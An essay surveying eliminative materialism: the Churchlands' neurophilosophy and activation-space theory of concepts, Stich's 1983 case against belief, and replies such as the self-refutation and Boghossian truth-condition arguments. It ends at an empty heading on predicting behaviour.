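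When Patricia Churchland began studying the brain in about 1978, most materialist philosophers were functionalists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they thought the details of the brain might matter to a doctor but were irrelevant to a theory of mind. The encyclopedia calls her book *Neurophilosophy* (1986) a major turning point. Reviewing the book in *A Tour of the Human Mind*, Nadel described her as "vociferously opposed" to folk psychology.

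Her programme gave psychology a larger role than that description suggests. She and the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski set it out in *Neural Representation and Neural Computation* (1990). They argued that researchers should work on every level of the nervous system at once, from the single cell to behaviour. Theories at different levels then "co-evolve" by correcting each other, sometimes so deeply that researchers redescribe the facts they set out to explain. Researchers can study memory or perception before they understand every neuron, but they need some framework to start from, and folk psychology is better than none.

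Research on the hippocampus and the basal ganglia, for example, separated memory for facts from memory for skills, and Patricia Churchland told Mölder that ordinary people now draw the distinction too. She expected something similar to happen to self-control. Some rats that are good at waiting for a larger reward are bad at cancelling an action they have already begun, and the two abilities depend on somewhat different circuits. In both cases scientists divided an everyday category, but no one concluded that memory or self-control does not exist.

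In *Intertheoretic Reduction* (1999), an essay first published in 1990, the Churchlands placed changes of theory on a scale. At one end is smooth reduction, in which the old theory survives as a special case of the new one. Newton, for example, could deduce Kepler's laws of planetary motion from his own mechanics, given that planets are tiny compared with the sun. In the middle is the replacement of Newton's mechanics by Einstein's. The old laws still give nearly correct results at low speeds, but the new theory describes a different set of properties. Newton took length to be a property that a body has in itself, whereas in relativity a body has a length only relative to a frame of reference. At the far end is elimination, as with phlogiston or caloric, the fluid that people once identified with heat. The Churchlands suggested that "beliefs" and the "will" might also be eliminated, in favour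 of "some quite different story of information storage and behavior initiation".

They also described theories that could not be reduced to others. Physicists expected for forty years to derive Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism from the mechanics of an ether thought to fill all space. Then relativity ruled out the ether, and Maxwell's theory turned out to be fundamental. So a failed reduction can mean that the old theory is false, or that it never needed reducing.

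The scale describes the history better than Savitt's division of theory changes into conservative and radical ones. But the Churchlands did not say how far along it a theory's entities have to be before people should deny that those entities exist. Physicists revised the notion of length about as deeply as any other, and they still measure lengths.

Paul Churchland had argued in *Matter and Consciousness* (1984) that belief was likely to be eliminated. Neuroscientists could explain behaviour successfully in vastly many ways, he wrote, and only a few of those would mirror the structure of folk psychology, so elimination starts out more probable than reduction. This argument is weak because the number of possible theories of a certain kind is poor evidence of how probable that kind is. Before the nineteenth century, someone could have argued in the same way that temperature was unlikely to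 match anything in a theory of molecules. Churchland granted that good independent evidence for folk psychology would reduce elimination's advantage, and his opponents think folk psychology's everyday predictions provide that evidence.

His other new evidence came from brain damage. He argued that folk psychology seems adequate when people apply it to normal brains, but that it can hardly describe, let alone explain, the strange deficits that some injuries cause. He compared this to the failure of Newton's mechanics near the speed of light. The comparison supports revision at least as well as elimination, since that failure did not show that bodies don't exist.

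### The "wrong level" objection

Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn thought that neuroscientists who looked for beliefs among neurons were looking at the wrong level. Churchland and Sejnowski set out two arguments for this position. The first, from the functionalists, was that many different materials could play the role of a belief. The second was that psychologists explain thoughts by relations of meaning and logic. A psychologist can say that a woman believes Mars is warmer than Venus because she deduced it from other things she knew, whereas a neuroscientist can describe only how one state of her brain caused another. Patricia Churchland recalled Daniel Dennett complaining similarly that studying neurons to understand thinking was like studying a computer's motherboard to understand a program.

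In reply, the Churchlands pointed out that temperature is the average kinetic energy of molecules only in a gas. In a solid, the energy of the vibrating particles keeps switching between kinetic and potential forms. A very hot plasma has no molecules at all, and even a vacuum has a temperature, which depends on the wavelengths of the radiation passing through it. Nobody concludes that the science of heat is independent of the rest of physics. Belief might likewise be one thing in a human being and another in a Martian, and neuroscientists could still explain the human kind in steps, explaining large systems by networks and networks by cells. Patricia Churchland and Sejnowski expected meaning to turn out to be a biological relation, which they hoped to explain by how animals evolve and learn to pick out the features of the world they need. She added that brains have no clear division between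 software and hardware, since learning changes the wiring.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks neuroscience is irrelevant to belief, but it does not favour elimination, because temperature exists in all four cases. If belief is like temperature, neuroscientists who found different states underlying it in different creatures would have found several reductions of belief.

Fodor had another argument for inner sentences, which *Some Remarks on Jerry Fodor's Arguments for a Language of Thought* reconstructs from his 1987 book. Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". Fodor called this feature of language systematicity, and explained it by saying that sentences have parts that people can recombine. To understand a sentence is to grasp the thought it expresses, so thought must be systematic too, and thoughts must also have recombinable parts. In 1988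 he and Pylyshyn used this argument against neural networks. An engineer could build a network that can represent John loving Mary but not Mary loving John, so minds being networks would not explain why people who can think one of these thoughts can always think the other. A network that did explain this by implementing symbols would only be the hardware on which the language of thought runs.

Churchland and Sejnowski hoped, in response, that a better understanding of networks might eventually show how brains learn and represent language, and so explain the kinds of meaning that depend on it. Neural networks trained on text now handle both sentences about John and Mary easily, so a network can be systematic, although this leaves open whether it achieves this by implementing something like symbols. Fodor's argument also proves less than he wanted, because systematic thought requires only representations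 with recombinable parts, and these need not be sentences. A map contains no sentences, but if it can show a church north of a river, it can also show a river north of a church.

### A thought as a point in a space

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes a neural network as a simplified model of the brain. The network consists of many units, which correspond to neurons, and weights, which measure the strengths of the connections between units. Each unit has some level of activity at any moment. Together, these levels specify a point in an "activation space" with one dimension for every unit, just as three numbers specify a position in a room. The Churchlands proposed that a brain represents its present situation by such a point.

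Colour provides a small example. Suppose that three neurons respond to colour, each with an activity between 0 and 100, and that typical samples produce these (invented) patterns:

| Sample | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 90 | 20 | 10 |
| Orange | 80 | 50 | 10 |
| Blue | 10 | 30 | 90 |

A new sample produces the pattern (85, 30, 12). Its distance from typical red is the square root of 5² + 10² + 2², which is about 11. Its distance from typical orange is about 21, and from typical blue about 108. The sample is therefore in the region of points closest to typical red, and on this account that region is the concept of red. Reds are typical near the middle of the region and doubtful near its edge.

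If neuron B stops working, the distance between red and orange shrinks from about 32 to 10, and they become hard to tell apart. The Churchlands thought that human colour sensations form a three-dimensional space of roughly this sort, and that the main kinds of colour blindness result from losing a dimension. They described tastes as points in a four-dimensional space, one dimension for each of four types of receptor on the tongue.

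The weights determine which point each input leads to, so they hold the network's general knowledge, and learning means adjusting them. A person can recognise a half-hidden face because an incomplete input can still lead to the right region. People can retrieve relevant memories quickly for a similar reason. Paul Churchland's 1981 list of things folk psychology can't explain included perception, memory and learning, and he now had at least the beginning of an account of them.

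It is less clear that the account replaces belief. A point in activation space represents what is happening now, but a sleeping woman still believes that the bank shuts on Sundays. If anything in the network corresponds to that belief, it must be in the weights, along with everything else she knows. Ramsey, Stich and Garon based an argument for eliminativism on this fact in 1990. Paul Churchland's inference was more direct. In a passage that Clark quotes, he says that neuroscientists will probably not discover "sentences in the head", or any other structure that corresponds to individual beliefs, and infers that folk psychology is false.

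Clark replies that Paul Churchland's own examples seem to include what Churchland says is missing. Churchland had suggested that a network could have a region of its space for a mouse eating sesame seeds. He had also discussed a network that sorts mines from rocks, and at times came close to describing it as believing that an object is a mine. Clark agrees that this network is too simple to have real beliefs, but he would think the same of an equally simple machine that used sentences. If a creature as capable as a person had a region for the mouse and its seeds, it would be hard to deny that something in the creature corresponds to its belief. Clark doubts that brains have such convenient regions, and he would rather attribute the belief to the whole creature.

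### Whether two brains can share a concept

Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised a different problem in 1992. If a concept is a position in a space, then two people share a concept only if their spaces have the same dimensions, but different brains have different numbers of neurons, connected in different ways. The Churchlands could say that a dimension in one brain has the same meaning as a dimension in another, but they would then have to explain what makes the two meanings the same, which is what the theory was supposed to explain. The objection matters because psychology needs generalisations that cover many people. If no two people have the same concept, no law about people who believe that the bank is shut could apply to more than one of them.

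Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell answered with an experiment in *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998), and published a longer version in 2000. They proposed comparing the distances between points and ignoring the dimensions. In the colour example, red is about 32 from orange, orange is 108 from blue, and red is 114 from blue. If another brain used four neurons for colour and the corresponding distances were 16, 54 and 57, its space would have an extra dimension and be half the size, but the colours would have the same arrangement. Correlation is unaffected by scale, so the correlation between the two sets of distances would be exactly 1.

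Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The networks received the samples in four different codes, which played the part of different sense organs:

- twelve light readings for each sample, as numbers between 0 and 1
- the same readings as strings of binary digits
- the same readings, each spread as a bump of activity over five units
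- a three-digit serial number for each sample, which carried some information about colour because the samples were in colour order.

Each network had three hidden units between its inputs and outputs. For each code, Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks that started from different random weights, then measured the distances between samples in the space of the hidden units. These distances had correlations above 0.87 between networks that used the same code, and above 0.8 between networks that used different codes for the light readings. The correlations between these networks and the ones that used serial numbers were somewhat lower.

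In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Networks with one or two units failed to learn the task. Among the rest, networks that used the same code had an average correlation of about 0.93 with each other, however many units they had. The arrangement's correlation with the input code was only 0.2 to 0.3, so it was not just a copy of the input. But networks that used light readings now had a correlation of only about 0.3 with networks that used serial numbers. Laakso and Cottrell thought shorter training was the most likely cause.

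The results show that two spaces can be compared even when the networks have different numbers of neurons, which answers part of Fodor and Lepore's challenge. The evidence about different senses is weaker, because in the first experiment two of the codes for the light readings were almost perfectly correlated before any training, and the one code that differed substantially produced the poorest matches. Laakso and Cottrell also taught every network the same five labels. Any network that puts reds near reds and far from blues will have a similar pattern of distances, so some agreement was to be expected. Nobody had yet shown that two people's thoughts about banks or presidents have matching arrangements.

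The method also requires matching each point in one network with a point in the other, and Laakso and Cottrell matched them by the samples that produced them. Fodor and Lepore could say that the content then depends partly on the link to the sample. Neuroscientists now use a related method, representational similarity analysis, to compare brains with artificial networks, but Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that it can lead them to wrong conclusions about the underlying mechanisms. Even a successful comparison would have been awkward for the Churchlands, because the better two brains' arrangements match, the easier it is to say that their owners share concepts, and perhaps beliefs.

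### From elimination towards revision

In *Matter and Consciousness*, Paul Churchland explained eliminative materialism to students as the view that the concepts of folk psychology, among them "belief, desire, fear, sensation, pain, joy", will be discarded, as phlogiston was. Later in the chapter, he allowed that the outcome might be a mixture of reduction and elimination, and that "revisionary materialism" might be a better name for this, but he expected large changes, closer to elimination. In the preface to the 1988 edition, he said that recent science tended to support both the reductive and the eliminative versions of materialism.

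He soon became more conciliatory about sensations. In *Brainwork*, a review of Churchland's 1989 essay collection, McCauley (1993) found that Churchland "relaxes his eliminativism at various points" and seemed to accept that felt qualities such as the look of red are identical with brain states. That fits the work on colour, which identifies a sensation of red with a point in a neural space. According to McCauley, Churchland stayed unsympathetic to folk psychology. In *Plato's Camera* (2012), Churchland still wanted to replace the sentence as the basic unit of knowledge, and he described a trained brain as containing maps that are more or less accurate.

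Patricia Churchland put the change most plainly in her interview with Mölder: "I wish now that we never used the word 'eliminate'", which they had taken from Rorty. She said she no longer called herself an eliminative materialist because everybody misunderstood the term. She described the original idea as a prediction that some everyday mental concepts might change as people learned more about the brain, and said that how much they would change had always been an open question. The concept of a goal would probably survive nearly intact. She said it was "never part of the story" that the category of fear would disappear. But fear is on Paul Churchland's 1984 list, so her summary is milder than what he had written.

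Belief is the exception. In the same interview, she said that the main point of eliminative materialism had been to replace the notion of belief with a very different kind of representation, one that infants and rats could have. Yet she didn't say that people have no beliefs. In *How Do Neurons Know?* (2004), she wrote that some of what she knows is "knowledge that", the kind people report with a "that" clause. In 2015 she said that nonpropositional knowledge is almost certainly "more fundamental than propositional knowledge". If so, propositional knowledge exists, and a person who knows that the bank is shut has at least one propositional attitude.

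## Stephen Stich's case against belief, 1983

The Churchlands expected neuroscience to undermine belief. Stephen Stich thought belief was open to doubt even if minds work as Fodor supposed, by operating on inner sentences as a computer operates on symbols. In his 1983 book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science: The Case Against Belief*, Stich began by asking what people mean when they say that someone believes something. He answered that they are comparing the person with themselves, by a standard that changes from one conversation to the next. He argued that scientists should not classify mental states in this way.

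### What a belief report means

In the chapter *A Content Theory of Belief*, Stich says that a speaker who utters "Andrea believes that lead floats on mercury" claims that Andrea has a belief and performs "a little skit" to show which one. The skit consists of uttering the words "lead floats on mercury" without asserting them. Stich took from Donald Davidson the idea that "that" points to the words after it, much as it points to a rude gesture when someone says "the boy went like that" and makes the gesture. On this account, "S believes that p" means roughly that S is in a belief state similar to the one that would typically cause the speaker to say "p".

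Stich included the word "typically" because liars say things they don't believe. He assumed that most assertions are sincere and that sincere assertions have a common kind of cause. He wrote "would" because people can report beliefs that nobody has ever expressed. Probably no one has sincerely asserted that Buckingham Palace is full of pickles, but people can easily understand the claim that someone believes it. Calling something a belief state means that it has the causal role functionalists describe. Stich did not add that it must be an inner sentence, because he found nothing in folk psychology that requires this.

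Earlier accounts had required the two states to have identical content. Stich required only similarity, which he thought people judge mainly in three ways:

- **Causal pattern:** the two states have similar causes in perception and lead to similar inferences and actions.
- **Ideology:** the two people have similar other beliefs about the same subjects. (The term has nothing special to do with politics.)
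- **Reference:** the words the two people would use to express their beliefs refer to the same things.

Stich illustrates reference with two men who know very little history. Tom, a modern American, has picked up a few facts about Dwight Eisenhower, whom he knows only as "Ike". Dick, who lives in Victorian England, has picked up parallel facts about an invented politician, Reginald Angell-James, also nicknamed "Ike". Both men say that Ike was a politician who played a lot of golf. Their states have the same causal pattern and the same surroundings. Yet most people Stich asked were inclined to say that the men have different beliefs, because one belief is about Eisenhower and the other about Angell-James, though one noted psychologist disagreed.

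### Mrs. T

Stich's main evidence that surrounding beliefs matter is the case of Mrs. T, who worked for his family when he was a child. He tells her story in *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, another chapter of the book. As a young woman she followed politics closely, and the 1901 assassination of President William McKinley shocked her deeply. In her sixties she still often described it and explained its political effects.

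In her seventies her memory began to fail, though her reasoning seemed as sharp as ever. At first she forgot recent things, such as where she had left her knitting. Later she forgot the difference between the Senate and the House, and then what a president does and who George Washington was. Some weeks before she died, when someone asked what had happened to McKinley, she could still say that he was assassinated. But she did not know whether he was alive or dead, and could not say what an assassination is or whether assassinated people die. She had forgotten what dying is, and could not say whether she had died herself.

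Stich asked people whether Mrs. T still believed, at that point, that McKinley was assassinated. Nearly all of them said no.

Stich simplified the case by supposing that the illness destroyed only memories, and that beliefs are sentences on a tiny screen in the head. The illness erased almost every sentence but left "McKinley was assassinated", which kept all its causal powers. If someone could put "assassinated people die" back on the screen, Mrs. T would infer that McKinley was dead, as she would have at forty. So if a belief were just a state with a certain causal pattern, she would still have had this one. Since people say she did not, Stich concluded that they also consider her related beliefs when judging whether she holds it. She did not stop believing it at any particular moment. Her state gradually became less like the one that would lead other people to say the same words.

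In *Replies to Critics*, Stich later said the lesson was that attributions of content depend on how similar two people's entire stocks of belief are. The case seems to support a weaker claim. Forgetting what death is could clearly have affected her belief about McKinley, because nobody can believe that a man was assassinated without some idea of what that means, but it is hard to see how forgetting where she had left her knitting could have. Perhaps a person needs only the beliefs that make up a grasp of the concepts involved. Even then, the vagueness would remain, because it is unclear which beliefs a grasp of death requires.

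The evidence is also limited because Stich relied on his own intuitions and those of a few colleagues and students. He came to doubt that the intuitions of academic philosophers are a good guide to how ordinary people attribute beliefs.

### A standard that shifts

Mrs. T's case also shows how much our willingness to attribute a belief depends on the conversation. Stich imagines telling her that her husband is receiving electric shocks, and that she can stop them by pressing the red button if McKinley was assassinated or the green button if he was not. She rushes to the red button. Now it seems natural to say that she did so because she believed that McKinley was assassinated. Her state is the same as before, but the story draws attention to the inferences she can make from it, which are normal.

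Peter, another of Stich's characters, is colour-blind without knowing it. While packing away Christmas decorations as a shop clerk, he puts a bright green ball in the box for red ones. A colleague tells him that he can't really believe the ball is red, which seems fair. Later Peter works as a night attendant at a chemical factory, with orders to pull the red lever if an alarm sounds. One night it sounds while a pile of papers is hiding the red lever, and he pulls a large green one, with disastrous results. Here people would readily say that he thought the lever was red. The judgments differ because people care about his eyesight in the shop and about his reasons for acting in the factory.

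Judgments of similarity often change like this. The USSR was more like Canada in climate and more like Cuba in politics, so which country it resembled more depended on what people were discussing.

Belief reports are relative to the observer because speakers use their own mental states as the standard. Suppose Alice says that E = mc² but knows almost no physics. A physicist who says that Alice believes E = mc² is comparing her state with one that is connected to a whole theory, and the match is poor. A classmate who has learned the same formula could also say that Alice believes it, but would be comparing two very similar states.

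Critics might object that belief doesn't come in degrees. Stich answered that it only seems not to because English has no word like "taller" for it. "Couch" has no such word either, but we can easily imagine a row of objects that starts with clear couches and gradually becomes less couch-like. Critics might also object that some belief reports are very precise. Stich replied that claims of similarity can be precise too. A gallery visitor may call two portraits very similar even though only one man wears earrings, but an expert comparing a Rembrandt with a forgery would not do so if the forger had left the earrings out.

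These are good answers, but they make it harder to infer from the vagueness of belief that beliefs don't exist, since the category of couches is also vague and couches exist. Stich's argument from vagueness is about what scientists should do with the category of belief.

### Children, animals and people with mental illness

If speakers use themselves as the standard, belief reports should work badly for anyone very unlike the speaker. Stich thought they do, and that psychologists study many such people and animals.

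When Stich's eight-year-old son said that E = mc², Stich was inclined to think that the boy's belief was radically different from the one he would express in the same words after ten more years of studying science. The mental state might hardly change in that time, but the boy would have learned a theory around it. Stich also imagines two quiz-show producers who want Alice to win a small prize but not the big one. One suggests asking her what E equals in Einstein's equation, and the other objects that she knows that. In their conversation, the objection is true. If the question were whether Alice could use the equation to solve a problem, people would be inclined to deny that she believes it.

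A dog called Fido chases a squirrel down an alley and barks at the foot of an oak. People would naturally say that Fido believes the squirrel is in the tree. But Fido might have chased a squirrel-shaped machine just as eagerly, and he has little grasp of the difference between animals and plants. Perhaps he believes only that there is a "furrel" in the tree, where "furrel" covers everything that Fido treats as a squirrel. Stich thought that "Fido believes that the squirrel is in the tree" is true in some conversations and false in others. He disagreed both with philosophers who had said that animals obviously have beliefs and with those who had said that animals have none because nobody can say exactly what the beliefs are.

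Stich's discussion of mental illness starts with a series of imaginary men, Dave 1 to Dave 9, who suddenly lose more and more of their ability to reason. Dave 8 still says that if it is raining he should take his umbrella, but when he learns that it is raining, he no longer concludes that he should take it. Stich was inclined to deny that Dave 8 still believes the "if" sentence. Turning to real cases, he wrote that some people with schizophrenia reason that since they and Napoleon are both great leaders, they must be Napoleon. He found no clear answer to whether such a person really believes it. He also mentions a man who insisted, apparently sincerely, that he was both Jesus Christ and a heap of dung. It is hard to say what this man believes, though a psychiatrist can report his words.

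Stich found a contradiction in people's judgments about such cases. They are inclined to say that someone who is mad enough could believe an obvious absurdity, but also that no ordinary sentence describes the beliefs of someone whose reasoning has failed that badly. He explained this by saying that "where nature doesn't itch, folk theory doesn't scratch." He supposed that folk psychology developed for everyday dealings between fairly similar people, who seldom had to judge exotic cases.

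Davidson, by contrast, had argued that if nobody can translate what people with radically unfamiliar views say, or state what they believe, there is no reason to think they have beliefs at all. The opposing argument starts from a long line of people, each with nearly the same beliefs as the next, with the speaker at one end and someone quite incomprehensible at the other. The person at the far end might get on in the world perfectly well, using states that work much as beliefs do. Stich thought folk psychology gives no clear or consistent answer about whether such a person has beliefs, but that people can have these belief-like states even when no English sentence describes them. A psychologist who wants to study these people therefore needs another way of telling their states apart.

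### The syntactic theory of mind

Stich proposed that psychologists classify mental states by form rather than content, an approach he called the syntactic theory of mind. An example from Fodor shows the difference. One computer program simulates the Six Day War and another simulates a game of chess, but by an unlikely accident they are identical once translated into machine code. The computer goes through the same steps with either program. Nothing about those steps makes the symbols stand for tanks rather than pawns, and one can explain each step while ignoring what the symbols stand for.

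Paul Churchland's law of inference was about what people believe. In the syntactic version, for any formulas A and B, anyone who has both "A" and "if A then B" stored in the way beliefs are will tend to store "B". This version applies to Mrs. T as much as to anyone else. A syntactic psychologist can say that she still has the McKinley sentence but has lost most of the others, and can predict what she will say and which button she will press, without deciding whether she "really believes" it. A psychologist could also describe Dave 8 as someone in whom this law has stopped working. Stich therefore thought syntactic theories would cover people whom content-based theories could not describe.

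He also had a more general argument, which dates from a 1978 paper. Its main premise is that only a person's current, internal, physical state matters to the psychological explanation of behaviour. Stich called this the principle of autonomy and states it again in *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax* (2011). Suppose an exact physical copy replaces Tom overnight. The copy will speak and move just as Tom would have done, but it has never heard of Eisenhower. If a name refers to whoever stands at the start of the causal chain that led to its use, the copy's word "Ike" does not refer to Eisenhower, and the copy lacks Tom's belief about him. Tom and the copy would behave alike while having different beliefs, so Stich concluded that the difference does not help to explain what they do.

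In a summary quoted in Lancaster University's *The Status of Folk Psychology 2*, William Lycan says that if Stich is right, many everyday statements that someone's belief or desire caused an action have no foundation.

One problem is that Tom and the copy behave alike only under some descriptions. Tom can sell his car by signing a form. The copy can make the same marks on the form but can't sell the car, because it doesn't own it. Stich accepted this and replied that psychologists should describe behaviour in terms that fit both. That may be good advice for someone studying how the brain controls a hand, but those terms leave out much of what people want psychology to explain, such as why Tom sold his car. Defenders of belief could also look for a kind of content that Tom and his copy share, as Fodor did.

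In *What's Wrong with the Syntactic Theory of Mind*, Egan argued that Stich had no basis for claiming that syntactic theories cover more than theories based on content. She held that syntactic theories capture no generalisations that content-based theories must miss. According to Stich's summary, she later argued that psychologists can describe the steps of a visual process without mentioning what its states represent, but need to mention it to explain why those steps amount to seeing how far away something is.

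The syntactic theory may be vague too. Psychologists can't see a sentence's form by looking at a brain, so they can tell that two people have sentences of the same form only by comparing what those people's states do. Dave 8's state no longer leads him from rain to umbrellas, and it is unclear whether the state is still an "if" sentence that he can't use or is no longer an "if" sentence. If the answer depends on how much his reasoning resembles other people's, the theory relies on similarity, which it was supposed to do without.

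The theory also assumes that thinking operates on something like sentences. Stich later acknowledged that neither his account nor Fodor's fits well with neural networks.

### What people say and what they do

None of this shows that there are no beliefs. To argue that there might be none, Stich turned to experiments on how people explain their own behavior. According to folk psychology, the same state that makes a man say there is a drink in the fridge also sends him there when he is thirsty. But a mind could have one store of information for talking and another for everything else. The two would usually agree, but when they did not, the person's actions would not fit what he said.

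Some of Stich's evidence came from attribution theory, a branch of social psychology. Attribution theorists hold that people work out the causes of their own feelings, often crudely, and that their conclusions affect what they feel and do. In a 1970 experiment, Michael Storms and Richard Nisbett gave placebo pills to people with insomnia. They told one group that the pills would cause alertness, warmth and a fast heartbeat, which are typical symptoms of insomnia, and another group that the pills would have the opposite effects. If attribution theory is correct, people in the first group should blame the pills for their symptoms, worry less and fall asleep sooner. People in the second group should conclude that they must be very upset to feel this way after taking a relaxing pill, and should take longer to fall asleep.

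Both predictions came true. On the nights with pills, the first group reported falling asleep 28% faster than before, and the second group reported taking 42% longer. But when asked why they had slept better, people in the first group did not mention the pill. They said, for example, that a worrying exam had gone well.

Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a similar result in a 1977 review, *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In an earlier experiment, volunteers took electric shocks of increasing strength. Some had first swallowed an inactive pill that they were told would cause trembling and palpitations. These people tolerated four times as much current as people who could blame their symptoms only on the shocks. Yet only 3 of 12 said they had attributed their symptoms to the pill.

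Wilson suggested that people have two fairly independent systems, a largely unconscious one that guides behaviour and a conscious one with which they try to put into words what the first is doing. Stich argued that if Wilson was right, no state does everything that beliefs do according to folk psychology. The state that leads someone to say "p" would not be the one that guides what the person does. Stich was strongly inclined to say that, in that case, there are no such things as beliefs.

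The experiments are weak support for such a large conclusion. The insomnia results rest on people's own estimates of how long they took to fall asleep, and when Kellogg and Baron repeated the study in 1975, they found the reverse effect. Even if the results are sound, the participants were wrong about why they slept well or put up with pain. People can misjudge the causes of their own behaviour and still have a single store of ordinary information, such as where the fridge is.

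Horgan and Woodward objected that Stich, like Churchland, had an "implausibly stringent" idea of how well folk psychology must fit a more detailed theory for both to be true. They also counted attribution theory among the psychological theories that use concepts much like belief. In the insomnia experiment, for example, attribution theorists explain why people fell asleep faster by saying that they attributed their racing hearts to the pill, and attributing an effect to a cause looks very much like believing that the cause produced it. So if the experiment worked, it was a surprising success for a theory modelled on folk psychology.

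A defender of belief can describe the sleepers as having an unconscious belief about the pill and a mistaken conscious belief about why they slept well. Many people already accept that beliefs can be unconscious, so this stretches folk psychology only a little. The answer would be much less convincing if psychologists found that the two systems share almost nothing, because there would then be two candidates for every belief and no good reason to choose one over the other. The experiments give no sign of such a complete split.

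### What the book concluded

Stich's firm conclusion was that the ordinary notion of belief "has no place in a mature cognitive science", as he wrote in *A Content Theory of Belief*. He argued that psychologists should classify states by their causal properties, or by something very close to them, and that people classify beliefs quite differently. Marras, in *Stephen Stich's From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*, called this a subtler thesis than the claim that the terms of folk psychology refer to nothing, because it concerns a way of sorting mental states that is unsuitable for scientific explanation. By itself, the thesis amounts to kind dissolution, under which beliefs would still exist, as weeds do, without forming a scientific kind. Stich later gave up even this conclusion, since by 2009 he accepted that several successful branches of psychology appear to use belief and its content.

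The book was much more cautious about whether beliefs exist. Stich said that it was "up for grabs" whether the terms of folk psychology refer to anything. He considered an outcome in which each person's belief turns out to be some syntactic state of that person. Everyday belief reports could then often be true, even though no scientific law mentioned belief. He would deny the existence of beliefs only if the mind turned out to be organised very differently from how folk psychology supposes. For example, it might have separate systems for speech and action, or it might not store beliefs as separate items, a possibility that he, Ramsey and Garon made the basis of their 1990 argument. Egan (2009) writes that Stich "used to be an eliminativist", but in 1983 his eliminativism was conditional on discoveries that nobody had yet made.

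Stich also needed a view about the word "belief" to get from such a discovery to "there are no beliefs", and his was much like Paul Churchland's. In *Leaving belief behind*, Stich (1986) held that the word gets its ordinary meaning from its place in a commonsense theory, so theorists who use it in a quite different sense are not talking about beliefs. He had not yet asked how wrong that theory would have to be for the word to refer to nothing, or whether reference works this way at all.

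## Defences of belief, 1984 to the present

Paul Churchland and Stich both thought that scientists might discover that beliefs do not exist. Some critics replied that no discovery could show this, because people cannot deny that beliefs exist without believing something. Others argued that people's success in predicting one another, or their certainty about what a particular person wants, outweighs any argument the eliminativists had offered. Still others thought the eliminativists had exaggerated what people commit themselves to when they talk about beliefs.

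### "Cognitive suicide"

The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker called the denial of belief "cognitive suicide", and she gave the threat of it a chapter in *Saving Belief* (1987). Devitt (1990), in *Transcendentalism About Content*, set out the simplest argument of this kind in four steps:

1. An eliminativist sincerely says that beliefs do not exist.
2. So this person believes that beliefs do not exist.
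3. So at least one belief exists.
4. So eliminativism is incoherent.

The sentence "There are no beliefs" doesn't contradict itself, and it was presumably true before there was any life. The problem supposedly arises when someone asserts it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the critic assumes that people must believe whatever they assert. But that assumption is part of folk psychology. Eliminativists expect scientists to find that something other than a belief lies behind a sincere assertion, so step 2 assumes what they deny.

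Patricia Churchland made this point in 1981 with a parody, which Joyce quotes in *Psychological fictionalism, and the threat of fictionalist suicide*. Some biologists once thought that living things are alive because they contain a vital spirit. Churchland imagined one of them arguing that anyone who denies this must be wrong, because a person without vital spirit would be dead, and "One cannot reason with dead men." The argument fails because the opponent thinks that something else keeps people alive.

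The parody is fair, but the two cases differ. Biologists can now explain in detail what keeps a body alive without vital spirit, but nobody can explain in comparable detail what a person is doing when they assert something, if not expressing a belief. Devitt agreed that eliminativists owe such an account, along with a very strong argument against folk psychology, and he thought none of them had come close to providing either. He thought this made eliminativism implausible, not incoherent. He also denied that eliminativists had to regard all speech as gibberish: "Talking is one thing, the folk theory of talking another." A successor to folk psychology would need its own way of telling speech from noise. Even Lycan, who thinks eliminativism is false, calls the self-refutation arguments "hopeless".

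### Boghossian's argument about truth

In 1990 Paul Boghossian published a much more sophisticated version of this argument, which starts from the content of beliefs. The belief that the bank is shut is true on the condition that the bank is shut, and both sides agreed that a state with no truth condition would not be a belief. Boghossian argued that the usual reasons for doubting that mental states have truth conditions apply equally to sentences. Eliminativists who rely on those reasons must therefore also deny that the sentence "The bank is shut" has a truth condition.

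Eliminativists might hold that every claim of the form "sentence S has truth condition p" is false. Littlejohn (2009), in *Content and Justification*, a review of Boghossian's collected papers, explains why Boghossian thought this failed. A sentence is false when the world does not meet its truth condition, so a false sentence must have one. If every claim about truth conditions is false, then those claims themselves have truth conditions, which the view denies.

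Alternatively, eliminativists might hold that such claims are neither true nor false because they don't describe anything. Some philosophers think this about "Murder is wrong", which they take to express an attitude. To show that this option also fails, Boghossian distinguished two conceptions of truth. On the deflationary conception, to call a sentence true is just to assert it again. The word is still useful, because a person who has forgotten what Goldbach's conjecture is can endorse it by calling it true. On the robust conception, truth is a real property that some sentences have. Crispin Wright (1993), in *Eliminative Materialism: Going Concern or Passing Fancy?*, reconstructs the argument as two claims that conflict:

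- If having a certain truth condition is not a real property of a sentence, then being true isn't one either, because whether a sentence is true depends partly on its truth condition.
- Every meaningful statement is true or false in the deflationary sense. So anyone who says that some statements are neither must mean truth in the robust sense, in which it is a real property.

In *Transcending Transcendentalism* (1991), Devitt and Rey answered both halves of the dilemma. They argued that eliminativists can use the deflationary notion to reject the robust one. "It is false that any sentence has a robust truth condition" then means only that no sentence has one. Boghossian conceded that his original argument did not work against this version. On the other half, eliminativists can deny that any sentence is robustly true without assuming that "true" names a property, just as an atheist can deny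 that anything is divine without assuming that "divine" names one.

Wright raised a different objection, that the two claims contradict each other only if the distinction between statements that describe reality and statements that don't is itself a robust fact. But that distinction depends on what the statements mean, and Boghossian's opponents already deny that there are robust facts about meaning. They can still say that it is correct, in a weaker sense, to draw the distinction in a certain place. Boghossian had ruled this out by assuming that there is only one concept of truth.

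These replies show that eliminativism is coherent, but also how much its supporters would have to replace. If sentences have no truth conditions, eliminativists need another way to explain how speech helps people deal with the world, and why an astronomer's statements serve people better than an astrologer's. Devitt and Rey, who were not eliminativists, called this a serious problem and mentioned Paul Churchland's theory of activation spaces as an attempt to solve it. But the problem arises only for eliminativists who object to content. Stich's suggestion that people might have one store of information for talking and another for acting is an objection to folk psychology's account of how the mind is organised, and both stores could still have truth conditions.

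### Predicting what people do

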